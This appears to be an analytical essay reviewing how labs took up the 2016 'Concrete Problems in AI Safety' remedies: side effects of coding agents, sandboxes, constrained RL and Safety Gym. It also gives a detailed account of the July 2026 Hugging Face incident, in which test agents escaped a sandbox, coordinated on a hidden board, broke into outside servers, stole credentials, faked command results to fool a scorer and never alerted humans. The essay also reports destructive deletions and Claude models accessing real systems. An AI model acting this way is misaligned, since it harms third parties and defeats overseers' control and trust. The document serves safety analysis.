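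The deletions of the virtual machines and the home folder also had different causes. The agent that deleted the virtual machines knew that nobody had named them, but assumed it had permission. The agent that deleted the home folder misunderstood what its command would do. Training an agent to respect a user's limits should help with the first kind of accident but may do little for the second. An impact penalty might not help with the second either if the agent had to estimate the impact itself, because it would mistake the home folder for a temporary one and expect no harm. A sandbox would still work, because it restricts what the agent can do regardless of what the agent believes.

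### Limits built into the product

In addition to training, companies restrict what coding agents can access. In the cloud, OpenAI's Codex works in an isolated container on the company's machines. On a user's own computer, it runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which lets it edit files only in the current workspace. In both cases it has no network access by default. If a command fails because of the local sandbox, the user can approve running it with full access.

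These limits would have stopped an agent from deleting a home folder. Vaughan claims that every reported Sol deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox, while Sottiaux says only that this was most commonly the case.

Users have reasons to switch the limits off. OpenAI launched cloud Codex without internet access, but users asked for the option to turn it on because an agent often needs to download software that the project depends on. OpenAI now lets users choose, for each project, which sites the agent may visit. It warns that internet access exposes the agent to malicious instructions on web pages and risks leaking credentials.

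Permission prompts let a human decide whether an agent may take an action. GPT-5.6 follows a written policy on which actions need the user's confirmation, and developers can supply their own. In OpenAI's tests of computer use, Sol scored 0.98 on asking before financial transactions, 0.99 before high-stakes messages and 0.93 on a general set. But users who are interrupted every few minutes get used to clicking "yes", and the prompts then stop protecting them. Anthropic gave this as a reason for adding a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, and reported that the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84% in its own use.

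OpenAI's auto-review hands some of these decisions to another model. When the agent tries to do something its sandbox forbids, the reviewer can allow it, refuse it or pass it to the user. According to OpenAI figures cited by Vaughan, the reviewer catches 96.1% of malicious behaviour and cuts interruptions by a factor of about 200. When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent finds a safer way by itself more than half the time.

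But an over-eager agent isn't malicious, and the reviewer may lack the facts to judge its actions. Vaughan describes an April 2026 case in which an agent rewriting a program in a new language decided that the work was complete enough to clean up. The reviewer approved its cleanup command, which deleted the whole project. (Vaughan names Sol as the agent, but OpenAI didn't publish even its preview card for GPT-5.6 until June.) A reviewer can recognise a dangerous command fairly easily, but to know that this one was a mistake, it would have had to check whether the rewrite was finished.

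Codex also blocks a list of commands outright. On 16 July, in the week of the Sol reports, OpenAI extended the list to cover more ways of writing a forced "rm". Such a list will always have gaps, because an agent can delete the same files with a few lines of Python that don't contain "rm".

### What users report

The largest public collection of such incidents is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which contains 3,607 user reports.

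| Label | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Over-eagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Unauthorised communication | 73 | 2.0% |
| Misuse of credentials | 49 | 1.4% |

The collection's write-up of the same title defines over-eagerness as overriding permissions or safeguards to do what the user wants. It attributes this to the large amount of RL that labs use to make models finish tasks. That fits OpenAI's suspicion about Sol's persistence, but a collection of complaints can't establish the cause.

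Of the reports, 78.8% describe negligible or minor damage. Another 618 describe damage that took real effort to recover from, and 121 describe irreversible or critical harm. These figures don't measure how often agents go wrong. The project collected public posts, mainly from programming communities, and people who have just lost a folder are much more likely to post than people whose agent did its job. On the other hand, users can't report damage they haven't noticed. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody verified the events.

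Smaller collections with stricter criteria contain the same kinds of harm. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) summarises a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that documented nearly 700 real cases, including deleted emails and files. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. That list would exclude an agent that deleted a home folder by mistake, although this is what the 2016 paper meant by an accident.

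### Named harms and unnamed ones

OpenAI's training resembles the 2016 proposals in two ways. The agent loses reward when it undoes a change that would have survived if it had left the file alone, which applies the comparison with doing nothing to one kind of object. The simulated user in the environment also resembles the suggestion that an agent could learn from many tasks which side effects matter. But OpenAI's training is less general than the proposals, because it targets one problem that had been noticed in Codex, reverting users' edits.

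The case for this approach is stronger now than it would have been in 2016. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the world can't tell a vase from a dust ball, so its designers need a penalty that covers everything. A language model has already been trained on text about vases, backups and production databases, and can usually explain why destroying them would be bad. A lab can therefore hope that training the model to avoid some harms will also lead it to avoid others described in that text.

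The results for GPT-5.6 are discouraging for that hope. Without cautious prompts, Sol did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on the harm that OpenAI had trained it to avoid, but it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take severity-3 actions in general. The two results come from different tests, and greater persistence may explain the second. Still, the training that protected a user's edits from being overwritten evidently didn't protect virtual machines that the user had never mentioned. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar with ethical dilemmas, where training on examples close to the test improved the test score and little else.

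Several kinds of damage are not among the harms that labs name. Some damage appears only after the session ends, such as when a changed setting stops next month's backup. Some comes from many agents each making a small change that would be harmless alone. Some affects people other than the user who never see the agent's work, as the AI company Hugging Face discovered in July 2026.

Coding agents make it easier to overcome one old obstacle, which is determining what would have happened without the agent. Nobody can observe the same afternoon in a real office both with and without a robot, but a lab can copy a container, leave one copy alone, let the agent work in the other and list every difference. A model could then judge which differences the user would object to, including ones that no test had specified. OpenAI already rebuilds whole codebases in containers for its deployment simulations,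 so much of the infrastructure exists. The comparison would still miss anything the agent sent over the network.

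## Safe exploration: constraints, simulators and sandboxes

The agents that deleted home folders had finished training. An agent that is still learning will make more mistakes of this kind, because it learns by trying unfamiliar actions. In an Atari game, a mistake can at worst lower the score, but a robot helicopter can crash and an industrial control system can wreck its machinery.

Many RL agents explore partly at random. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks one at random. Suppose it picks at random 1% of the time, from 50 actions, one of which destroys the machine. The chance of destroying the machine is only 1 in 5,000 per step, but it reaches 86% over 10,000 steps. Another method, R-max, treats anything untried as if it would give the highest possible reward, which draws the agent towards whatever it knows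 least about. Amodei and colleagues warned that cleverer exploration could be worse, since an agent that sticks to a bad plan may do more harm than one that acts at random.

Engineers usually dealt with this by hand. They could program a helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground, whatever the learning agent wanted. That works when the designers know every way things can go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid. Researchers had been looking for more general methods for years, and two thorough reviews already covered their work when Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems. They described six routes:

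- Risk-sensitive criteria: train the agent to avoid rare disasters, for instance by optimising its worst case instead of its average.
- Demonstrations: start from expert behaviour, so that the agent has less to find out for itself.
- Simulation: let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator and behave more cautiously outside it.
- Bounded exploration: let the agent try anything within a region where even the worst action does limited harm, such as high above the ground for a quadcopter.
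- A trusted policy: allow only actions from which a reliable backup controller could recover.
- Human checks: have the agent ask a person before it does something risky.

### Putting a price on danger

In 2019 three OpenAI researchers proposed a standard way to state the problem. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued for constrained RL, which keeps the task and the safety requirement apart. The agent earns reward for the task and separately runs up a cost for doing dangerous things. It should find the policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) that solves

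$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is a limit that the designer sets.

The usual method of solving this turns the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d) \,\big]$$

OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and sets it too low, the car may learn to drive recklessly because doing so is profitable. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

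Suppose policy A earns 10 at a cost of 4, policy B earns 8 at a cost of 1, and the limit is 2. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for both, so the agent compares $10 - 4\lambda$ with $8 - \lambda$. It prefers B when

$$8 - \lambda > 10 - 4\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Nobody has to work out the 2/3 beforehand, because training raises $\lambda$ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. Suppose each update moves $\lambda$ by a tenth of the gap. $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the agent picks A, exceeds the limit by 2, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.2. After four updates $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the agent switches to B. B's cost is 1 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.7 and then 0.6, and the agent goes back to A. From then on it uses A one time in three, and its average cost equals the limit of 2.

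A real agent would change more gradually, but the example represents the method accurately in two respects. The agent had to break the limit several times before the penalty was high enough to change its behavior. The limit also applies to the average, so an agent that goes far over it a third of the time can still comply. That might be acceptable for wear on a motor, but not for hitting people. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, which limit the probability of a high cost or the average cost of the worst outcomes.

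Another objection is that a designer who gets the reward wrong can get the cost wrong too, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues answered that cost functions could be trained on people's judgements, just as reward models are. They also expected costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards, because a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

### Safety Gym

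"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for a varied set of toy environments with pitfalls that a clever agent could foresee. OpenAI's Safety Gym was an attempt at such a set, though all its pitfalls were physical. A simulated robot had to reach a spot, press buttons or push a box in a cluttered area, and it incurred a cost for entering danger zones or touching things such as fragile vases. Combining three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter gave 18 environments, and the layout changed with every episode.

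Ray and colleagues tested two standard RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a Lagrangian price. They also tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), a more elaborate method that Achiam had published with others in 2017. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update and aims to stay close to the limit throughout training. The results, as a share of those for ordinary PPO, were:

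| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian price | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

The simpler Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit and CPO did not, which contradicted Achiam's own earlier paper. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO. They ran each method only three times per environment and tuned the settings by hand, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

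The Lagrangian agents' caution reduced their reward to between a quarter and a third of what ordinary agents earned, and to almost nothing with the four-legged robot, which is harder to control.

The limit was also generous, allowing 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so one that kept exactly to the limit would still have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. That is harmless in a simulator but would rule the method out on a factory floor. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard algorithms have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

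Later researchers worked on this weakness. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the main benchmarks measure safety by the cost of the trained policy, and proposes a separate measure for exploration. *ActSafe* (2024) aims to keep the cost bounded during learning as well by letting the agent try only policies already known to be safe, which makes good policies much harder to discover. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, still found the Lagrangian method a dependable but limited baseline. Recent papers include *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) and *SGPC* (2026).

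### Learning in the real world

Ray and colleagues expected RL to move out of simulators, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate. They cited two projects from 2018 that had already done so. In one, a car learned to follow a lane on a real road, rewarded for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. In the other, DeepMind and Google let a learned controller run the cooling in Google's data centres. The controller discarded actions in which it had low confidence and kept to a narrower range than the operators could use. A local control system checked each instruction, and the operators could take back control at any time.

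These projects relied mostly on the simpler methods of a human check, a bounded range and a trusted fallback. OpenAI noted that a barrier, or an automatic shutdown when someone comes near, may be enough for a robot arm in a factory. Such measures are more like the helicopter's hard-coded safety behaviour than like an agent that has learned what is dangerous, and they suit machines that do one job in one place.

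### Constraints for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, 2023) brought constrained RL to language models. Crowd workers compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model. RL then maximised the reward while a penalty weight $\lambda$, adjusted during training, held down the expected cost.

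Asking separate questions made the labels more consistent. Workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their test prompts, many of which they had designed to provoke harm. Human evaluators also found the answers more helpful. Some of this improvement must have come from the new attack prompts that the researchers added in the second and third rounds. They tested the adjustable weight on the penalty for harm more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights. The very high and very low weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

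Safe RLHF used the old method of constraints for a new purpose, to settle a conflict between two things the developers wanted from the finished model. It didn't need to make exploration safe, because a harmful answer produced during training goes to a grader and hurts nobody.

Safe RLHF limits average harm, as in the example with policies A and B, so a model can stay within the limit and still give a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists follow-up methods, including one that replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable one.

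Adding constraints to GRPO also poses a technical problem, because GRPO divides each attempt's score by the spread of scores in its group. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) showed that if developers combine the reward and the constraint penalties into one score before this division, raising the penalty on one constraint also changes the weight of the reward and of every other constraint. The paper's version of GRPO avoids this side effect, and it kept to its constraints better on a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task without losing performance.

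Among large companies, Meta came closest to adopting constrained RL. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) used it to post-train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Simple programs and language models judged whether each answer met a set of constraints, and the training favoured high-reward answers that met all of them. The researchers dropped the adjustable penalty for violations because it takes a lot of tuning.

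Xu and colleagues' constraints required mathematical answers to be correct and harmless questions to be answered rather than refused, so they had little to do with danger. They were needed because the reward model sometimes gave high scores to wrong answers and needless refusals. With ordinary PPO, the model's scores on coding tests dropped sharply after a certain point in training, which Xu and colleagues attributed to reward hacking. The scores kept improving when the constraints were applied. The paper presents this as research, and Meta does not appear to have documented a released model trained this way.

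OpenAI did put a related idea into a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe safety training for GPT-5 that aims for the most helpful answer within the limits of a content policy. One model scores an answer's helpfulness $h$ and another its safety $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose someone asks a question about fireworks that a bomb-maker might also ask. A complete answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.5$ receives 0.5, while safe general guidance with $h = 0.7$ and $s = 1$ receives 0.7. A seriously unsafe answer receives 0, however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, a model trained with this method answered such ambiguous questions more safely than a model trained to refuse, and was about as safe on openly malicious ones.

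The product is simpler than constrained RL and has no $\lambda$ to adjust. But it fixes the trade-off in advance, which Ray and colleagues had argued against. A complete answer that is only slightly unsafe, with $s = 0.8$, would earn 0.8 and beat the safe guidance. By the definition used here, constrained RL with an adjustable $\lambda$ is still academic for frontier models. OpenAI's training adopted its aim but used a different method.

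### Mistakes that cost nothing

Language models mostly removed the need for safe exploration in training. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning give a model a huge number of demonstrations before RL begins, so it rarely starts by acting at random. Amodei and colleagues had suggested using demonstrations to build a baseline policy and limiting how far exploration could move from it. The KL penalty in RLHF does much the same, although Ziegler and colleagues adopted it mainly for other reasons.

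Knowledge of this kind doesn't stop an agent with a command line from making mistakes, so labs also run its attempts in sandboxes. If it deletes every file or crashes the operating system there, the lab loses only a temporary copy. Beam, which rents out sandboxes, advises developers to replace the environment between attempts rather than clean it up. An online RL course from Daily Dose of Data Science describes the virtual machines that Cursor uses to train its coding model, Composer, as "resettable, side-effect-free copies".

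The sandbox combines two of the 2016 routes, because it is both a simulator and a bounded region in which even the worst action is recoverable. No attempt in a perfect sandbox does real harm, so in constrained RL terms the limit on harm never applies and the penalty weight stays at zero.

Labs adopted these routes as infrastructure, usually without calling them "safe exploration". gVisor (2026), an open-source project, describes how the Chinese company Tencent uses its software to train agents with RL in millions of sandboxes. gVisor places its own substitute for the core of the Linux operating system between the agent's programs and the host machine. Tencent chose it partly for this isolation, and also because it works with the company's existing tools, makes better use of graphics chips and costs less than small virtual machines, which need dedicated hardware. The drawback is that the substitute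 must support whatever software a training task needs.

The environments have become a large expense. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Many are imitations of office software, where an email the agent sends by mistake reaches no real person. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists copies of Slack, Gmail and Salesforce among them. Developers can combine these copies so that, for example, a message on the imitation Slack changes the agent's instructions halfway through a coding task.

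Labs would probably have built most of this infrastructure even if they had not been worried about accidents. RL needs thousands of attempts from the same starting point, which is only practical if each attempt has no lasting effects.

A sandbox protects the world from an agent in training, but it doesn't make the agent careful. If every mistake disappears with the container, the agent has no reason to avoid mistakes that the grader ignores, and it may keep making them on a computer that nobody can replace. But developers who want to teach caution can let an agent destroy many mock databases and penalise it each time. Ray and colleagues' complaint that agents must experience unsafe events to learn about them matters much less when those events do no real damage.

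### What the sandbox assumes

All of this depends on the agent being unable to affect anything outside the sandbox, which is hard to ensure over so many attempts. If one attempt in a million escaped, a training run of 10 million attempts would produce about ten escapes. If escaping also increased the agent's reward, RL would make further escapes more likely.

Live internet access is the most obvious gap in a sandbox. When Alibaba's Qwen team left it on, agents only downloaded solutions, which was harmless, but agents can use the same connection to upload data, log in to other systems or attack them. The assumption that sandboxes contain harm failed badly in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

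Shared services are a less visible gap in sandboxing. Thousands of sandboxes may fetch software from one internal server, or hold a password that also works elsewhere. If an agent changes something on that server, replacing the agent's container won't undo the change.

These gaps can become harder to close as developers make environments more realistic, because the easiest way to make a service look real is to connect the agent to the real one. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano explains that environments must mimic a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes tell when the environment is fake.

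Cursor has gone further and trains on its actual users. In March 2026 it described "real-time RL", in which it releases a version of Composer, turns people's interactions with it into rewards, and uses those to train the next version. It can release a new version every five hours. Cursor argues that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that models which imitate users introduce errors. Ray and colleagues gave almost the same reason in 2019 for expecting RL training to move beyond simulators.

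In this kind of training, an agent makes its mistakes in somebody's real project. The user is there to notice them, as in the human check from the 2016 list, but people still can't examine everything a fast agent does. Users can also reward the wrong thing, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI took a few days to begin rolling back that model, and Cursor could have released more than a dozen new versions in that time on a five-hour schedule.

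## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Labs use sandboxes for testing as well as training. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

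The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. This model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent. About 5% of the agents ran on Sol itself.

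### From a message board to a break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began on 12 May, during training, when an agent left the first note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but others found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

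On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board during an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff allowed the run to continue. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

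By the end of the next day, agents had set up a new board and regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its own systems, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face incident. In the separate intrusion, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*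 that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week.

### What the agents wanted

About 1,200 agents used the July board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

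METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent most of their effort making the cheat look legitimate. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% mainly wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

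OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the break-in gained them nothing.

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that set. Any one of the unsolved tasks was therefore far more likely to come up than any one of the other 700:

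$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Running time may explain part of this gap, because an agent that solves its task can stop, while one that is stuck keeps looking around. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

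Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious tests, nearly always meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI chose the dates the transcripts covered and could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation of that comes from OpenAI.

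### The five problems

All five problems from the 2016 paper appear in the incident, though some fit only loosely. ExploitGym was a test, so the agents were not learning from their scores in July, and any habits they had came from earlier training.

Of the five problems, reward hacking fits the incident best. When OpenAI reviewed that training, it found that an agent told to recreate a software library without seeing the original had gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and earned a reward. Agents also tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model, especially when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. Some of these attempts earned rewards too. A model trained this way would plausibly respond to a blocked task by looking for a way around the block.

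Some of the behaviour in July is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. Agents that were running out of budget risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many of them thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Still, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes an agent that cheats for its own reward, while these agents were helping others to cheat.

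The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect in the sense that the agents' score did not account for it. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The vase in the 2016 example happens to stand in the robot's path, but these agents went looking for other people's systems and often knew they had no permission to use them. One agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. An impact penalty might have discouraged the damage, but the agents' willingness to use systems without permission is a separate problem.

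Safe exploration concerns agents that are still learning, so it applies better to May and June than to July. In May and June, agents were learning by trial, and some of their trials reached the open internet. The July test does expose a weakness in relying on sandboxes, since attempts may not be independent.

Suppose getting out takes three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so among 1,000 isolated agents the chance that any gets out is about 0.1%. If the agents can share discoveries, the chance that the group makes all three is

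$$\left(1 - 0.99^{1000}\right)^3 \approx 99.99\%$$

The message board had the same kind of effect, because each agent could start from what the others had found.

OpenAI presents the board as a case of distributional shift. It trains models to work together through an official tool, and an improvised board was outside those conditions. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the research model had trained while the earlier board existed. More serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the model's training runs, and to that extent the model was repeating in the test what it had practised in training.

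The oversight failure was simpler than the problem described in the 2016 paper, and closer to the lax supervision at Uber than to a shortage of human judgement. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it had used them mostly on internal coding work and not on research runs. The agents wrote openly about cheating, so judging their behaviour didn't require rare expertise. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. People had also seen the message board in May and June and let the work continue.

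The difficulty that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described appeared during the investigation. METR and Redwood had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's misleading code submission was malicious. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific evidence of it.

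### Missing safeguards and later changes

The agents ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products: classifiers that block dangerous hacking work, instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review. OpenAI leaves the classifiers out of such tests to measure the most a model can do.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the production prompt and the software around the model could cut the rate of such attacks by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

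If the reduction applied evenly, 700 attackers would become seven. That might still be too many, since a single agent found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. But with so few agents willing to break the rules, the board might never have formed. The figure also measures the safeguards' performance on one test, which OpenAI designed after learning what had gone wrong.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It then announced several changes to RL runs for its most capable models:

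- Reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour will cover more of the training.
- Set thresholds will determine when staff must contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or fix it before the next one.
- Monitors now read the chain of thought during RL training and testing, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

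OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and either asking for clarification or stopping. This most directly addresses the impossible tasks.

Given what Baker and colleagues found in 2025, the monitors will stay useful only if OpenAI keeps their outputs out of the new rewards. By the definition used here, monitoring RL runs in this way became routine at OpenAI only after the break-in.

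### Bad luck, bad training or sloppiness?

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Some critics find this explanation too mundane and argue that closing particular loopholes and training against specific behaviours will not be enough if the model still has a tendency to cheat.

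OpenAI's own report partly supports them. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that when training on this scale, it is hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. OpenAI also values persistence, which models need for long tasks. Two of the three ingredients are therefore likely to be present again. *The Hugging Face Incident* takes a similar view of the cause, calling the event a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend.

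*Did OpenAI's new model go rogue* makes nearly the opposite criticism. It argues that breaking into servers is what systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to do, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. The charge of sloppiness is fair, given the warnings in May and June. But the agents' instructions limited them to one specified flaw in one target program, and their reasoning shows that many knew Hugging Face was not part of the task.

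### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the access.

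These models could reach the internet because Anthropic and its testing partner had left access open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but that never made it stop. An internal research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already compromised the target. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing.

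Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it attributed them to both kinds of failure. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution before they give it to a model. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old wording, "You do not have internet access", could turn out to be false.

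## Does bearing on product quality explain what labs took up?

By December 2026, at least one lab was routinely addressing some part of each problem, but many of the remedies proposed in 2016 had never been used outside research.

| Problem | Fate of the 2016 remedies | Fate of the problem | When labs took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Learned rewards became RLHF; debate and amplification, later relatives of delegation to sub-agents, are academic | Routine, through reward models, rubrics and automated code review | 2022 for RLHF, 2025 for code review |
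| Distributional shift | Varied training data became pre-training; reweighting data and detecting unfamiliar inputs are academic | Routine tests for hallucination and, at Anthropic, for behaviour in new situations | About 2020 for broad training data, 2025 for tests of behaviour |
| Reward hacking | Protected graders and mixed rewards are common; lookahead, blinding and indifference have no documented use | Routine search and repair, though models still hack | Mainly 2025 and 2026 |
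| Safe exploration | Simulators and bounded regions became sandboxes; constrained RL is academic | Mistakes in training rarely do harm unless an agent gets out | By 2025, as RL on agent tasks grew |
| Side effects | Impact penalties are academic | Routine at OpenAI for users' own edits, much less so for other damage | Late 2025 |

None of the five problems stayed wholly academic, but labs took up some remedies and not others, and they dealt with some parts of a problem years before the rest. One possible explanation is that labs worked on whatever improved product quality by making models better at what paying users want.

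That explanation can easily become circular. Sandboxes, for example, protect outsiders from an agent in training, but they also let a lab restart thousands of attempts with little effort. Someone who knows that labs use sandboxes is likely to count them as good for the product. If labs had ignored them, the same person could have argued that customers never see them. A fair test needs judgements of practical value from people who weren't trying to explain the outcome.

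### Practical value as the 2016 authors saw it

Amodei and colleagues commented on their problems' commercial value in passing but didn't rank the problems by it. Their clearest remarks concern scalable oversight and distributional shift. They expected semi-supervised RL to be useful regardless of its effect on safety, and wrote that a speech recogniser with reliable confidence on noisy and accented speech "would obviously have practical value". Engineers who could estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting could also adapt the model to that setting.

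"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes how reward hacking can hurt a product. An advertising system with a broken feedback loop loses revenue until somebody replaces it, and other systems can need a lot of extra engineering before they perform well. For safe exploration, the paper mentions convenience. Developers already trained robots in simulators, so better simulators would fit into their work, and a general method would spare them from writing special rules for each machine. For side effects, the paper mentions one modest benefit, that an agent might learn new tasks faster if it learned separately what to avoid.

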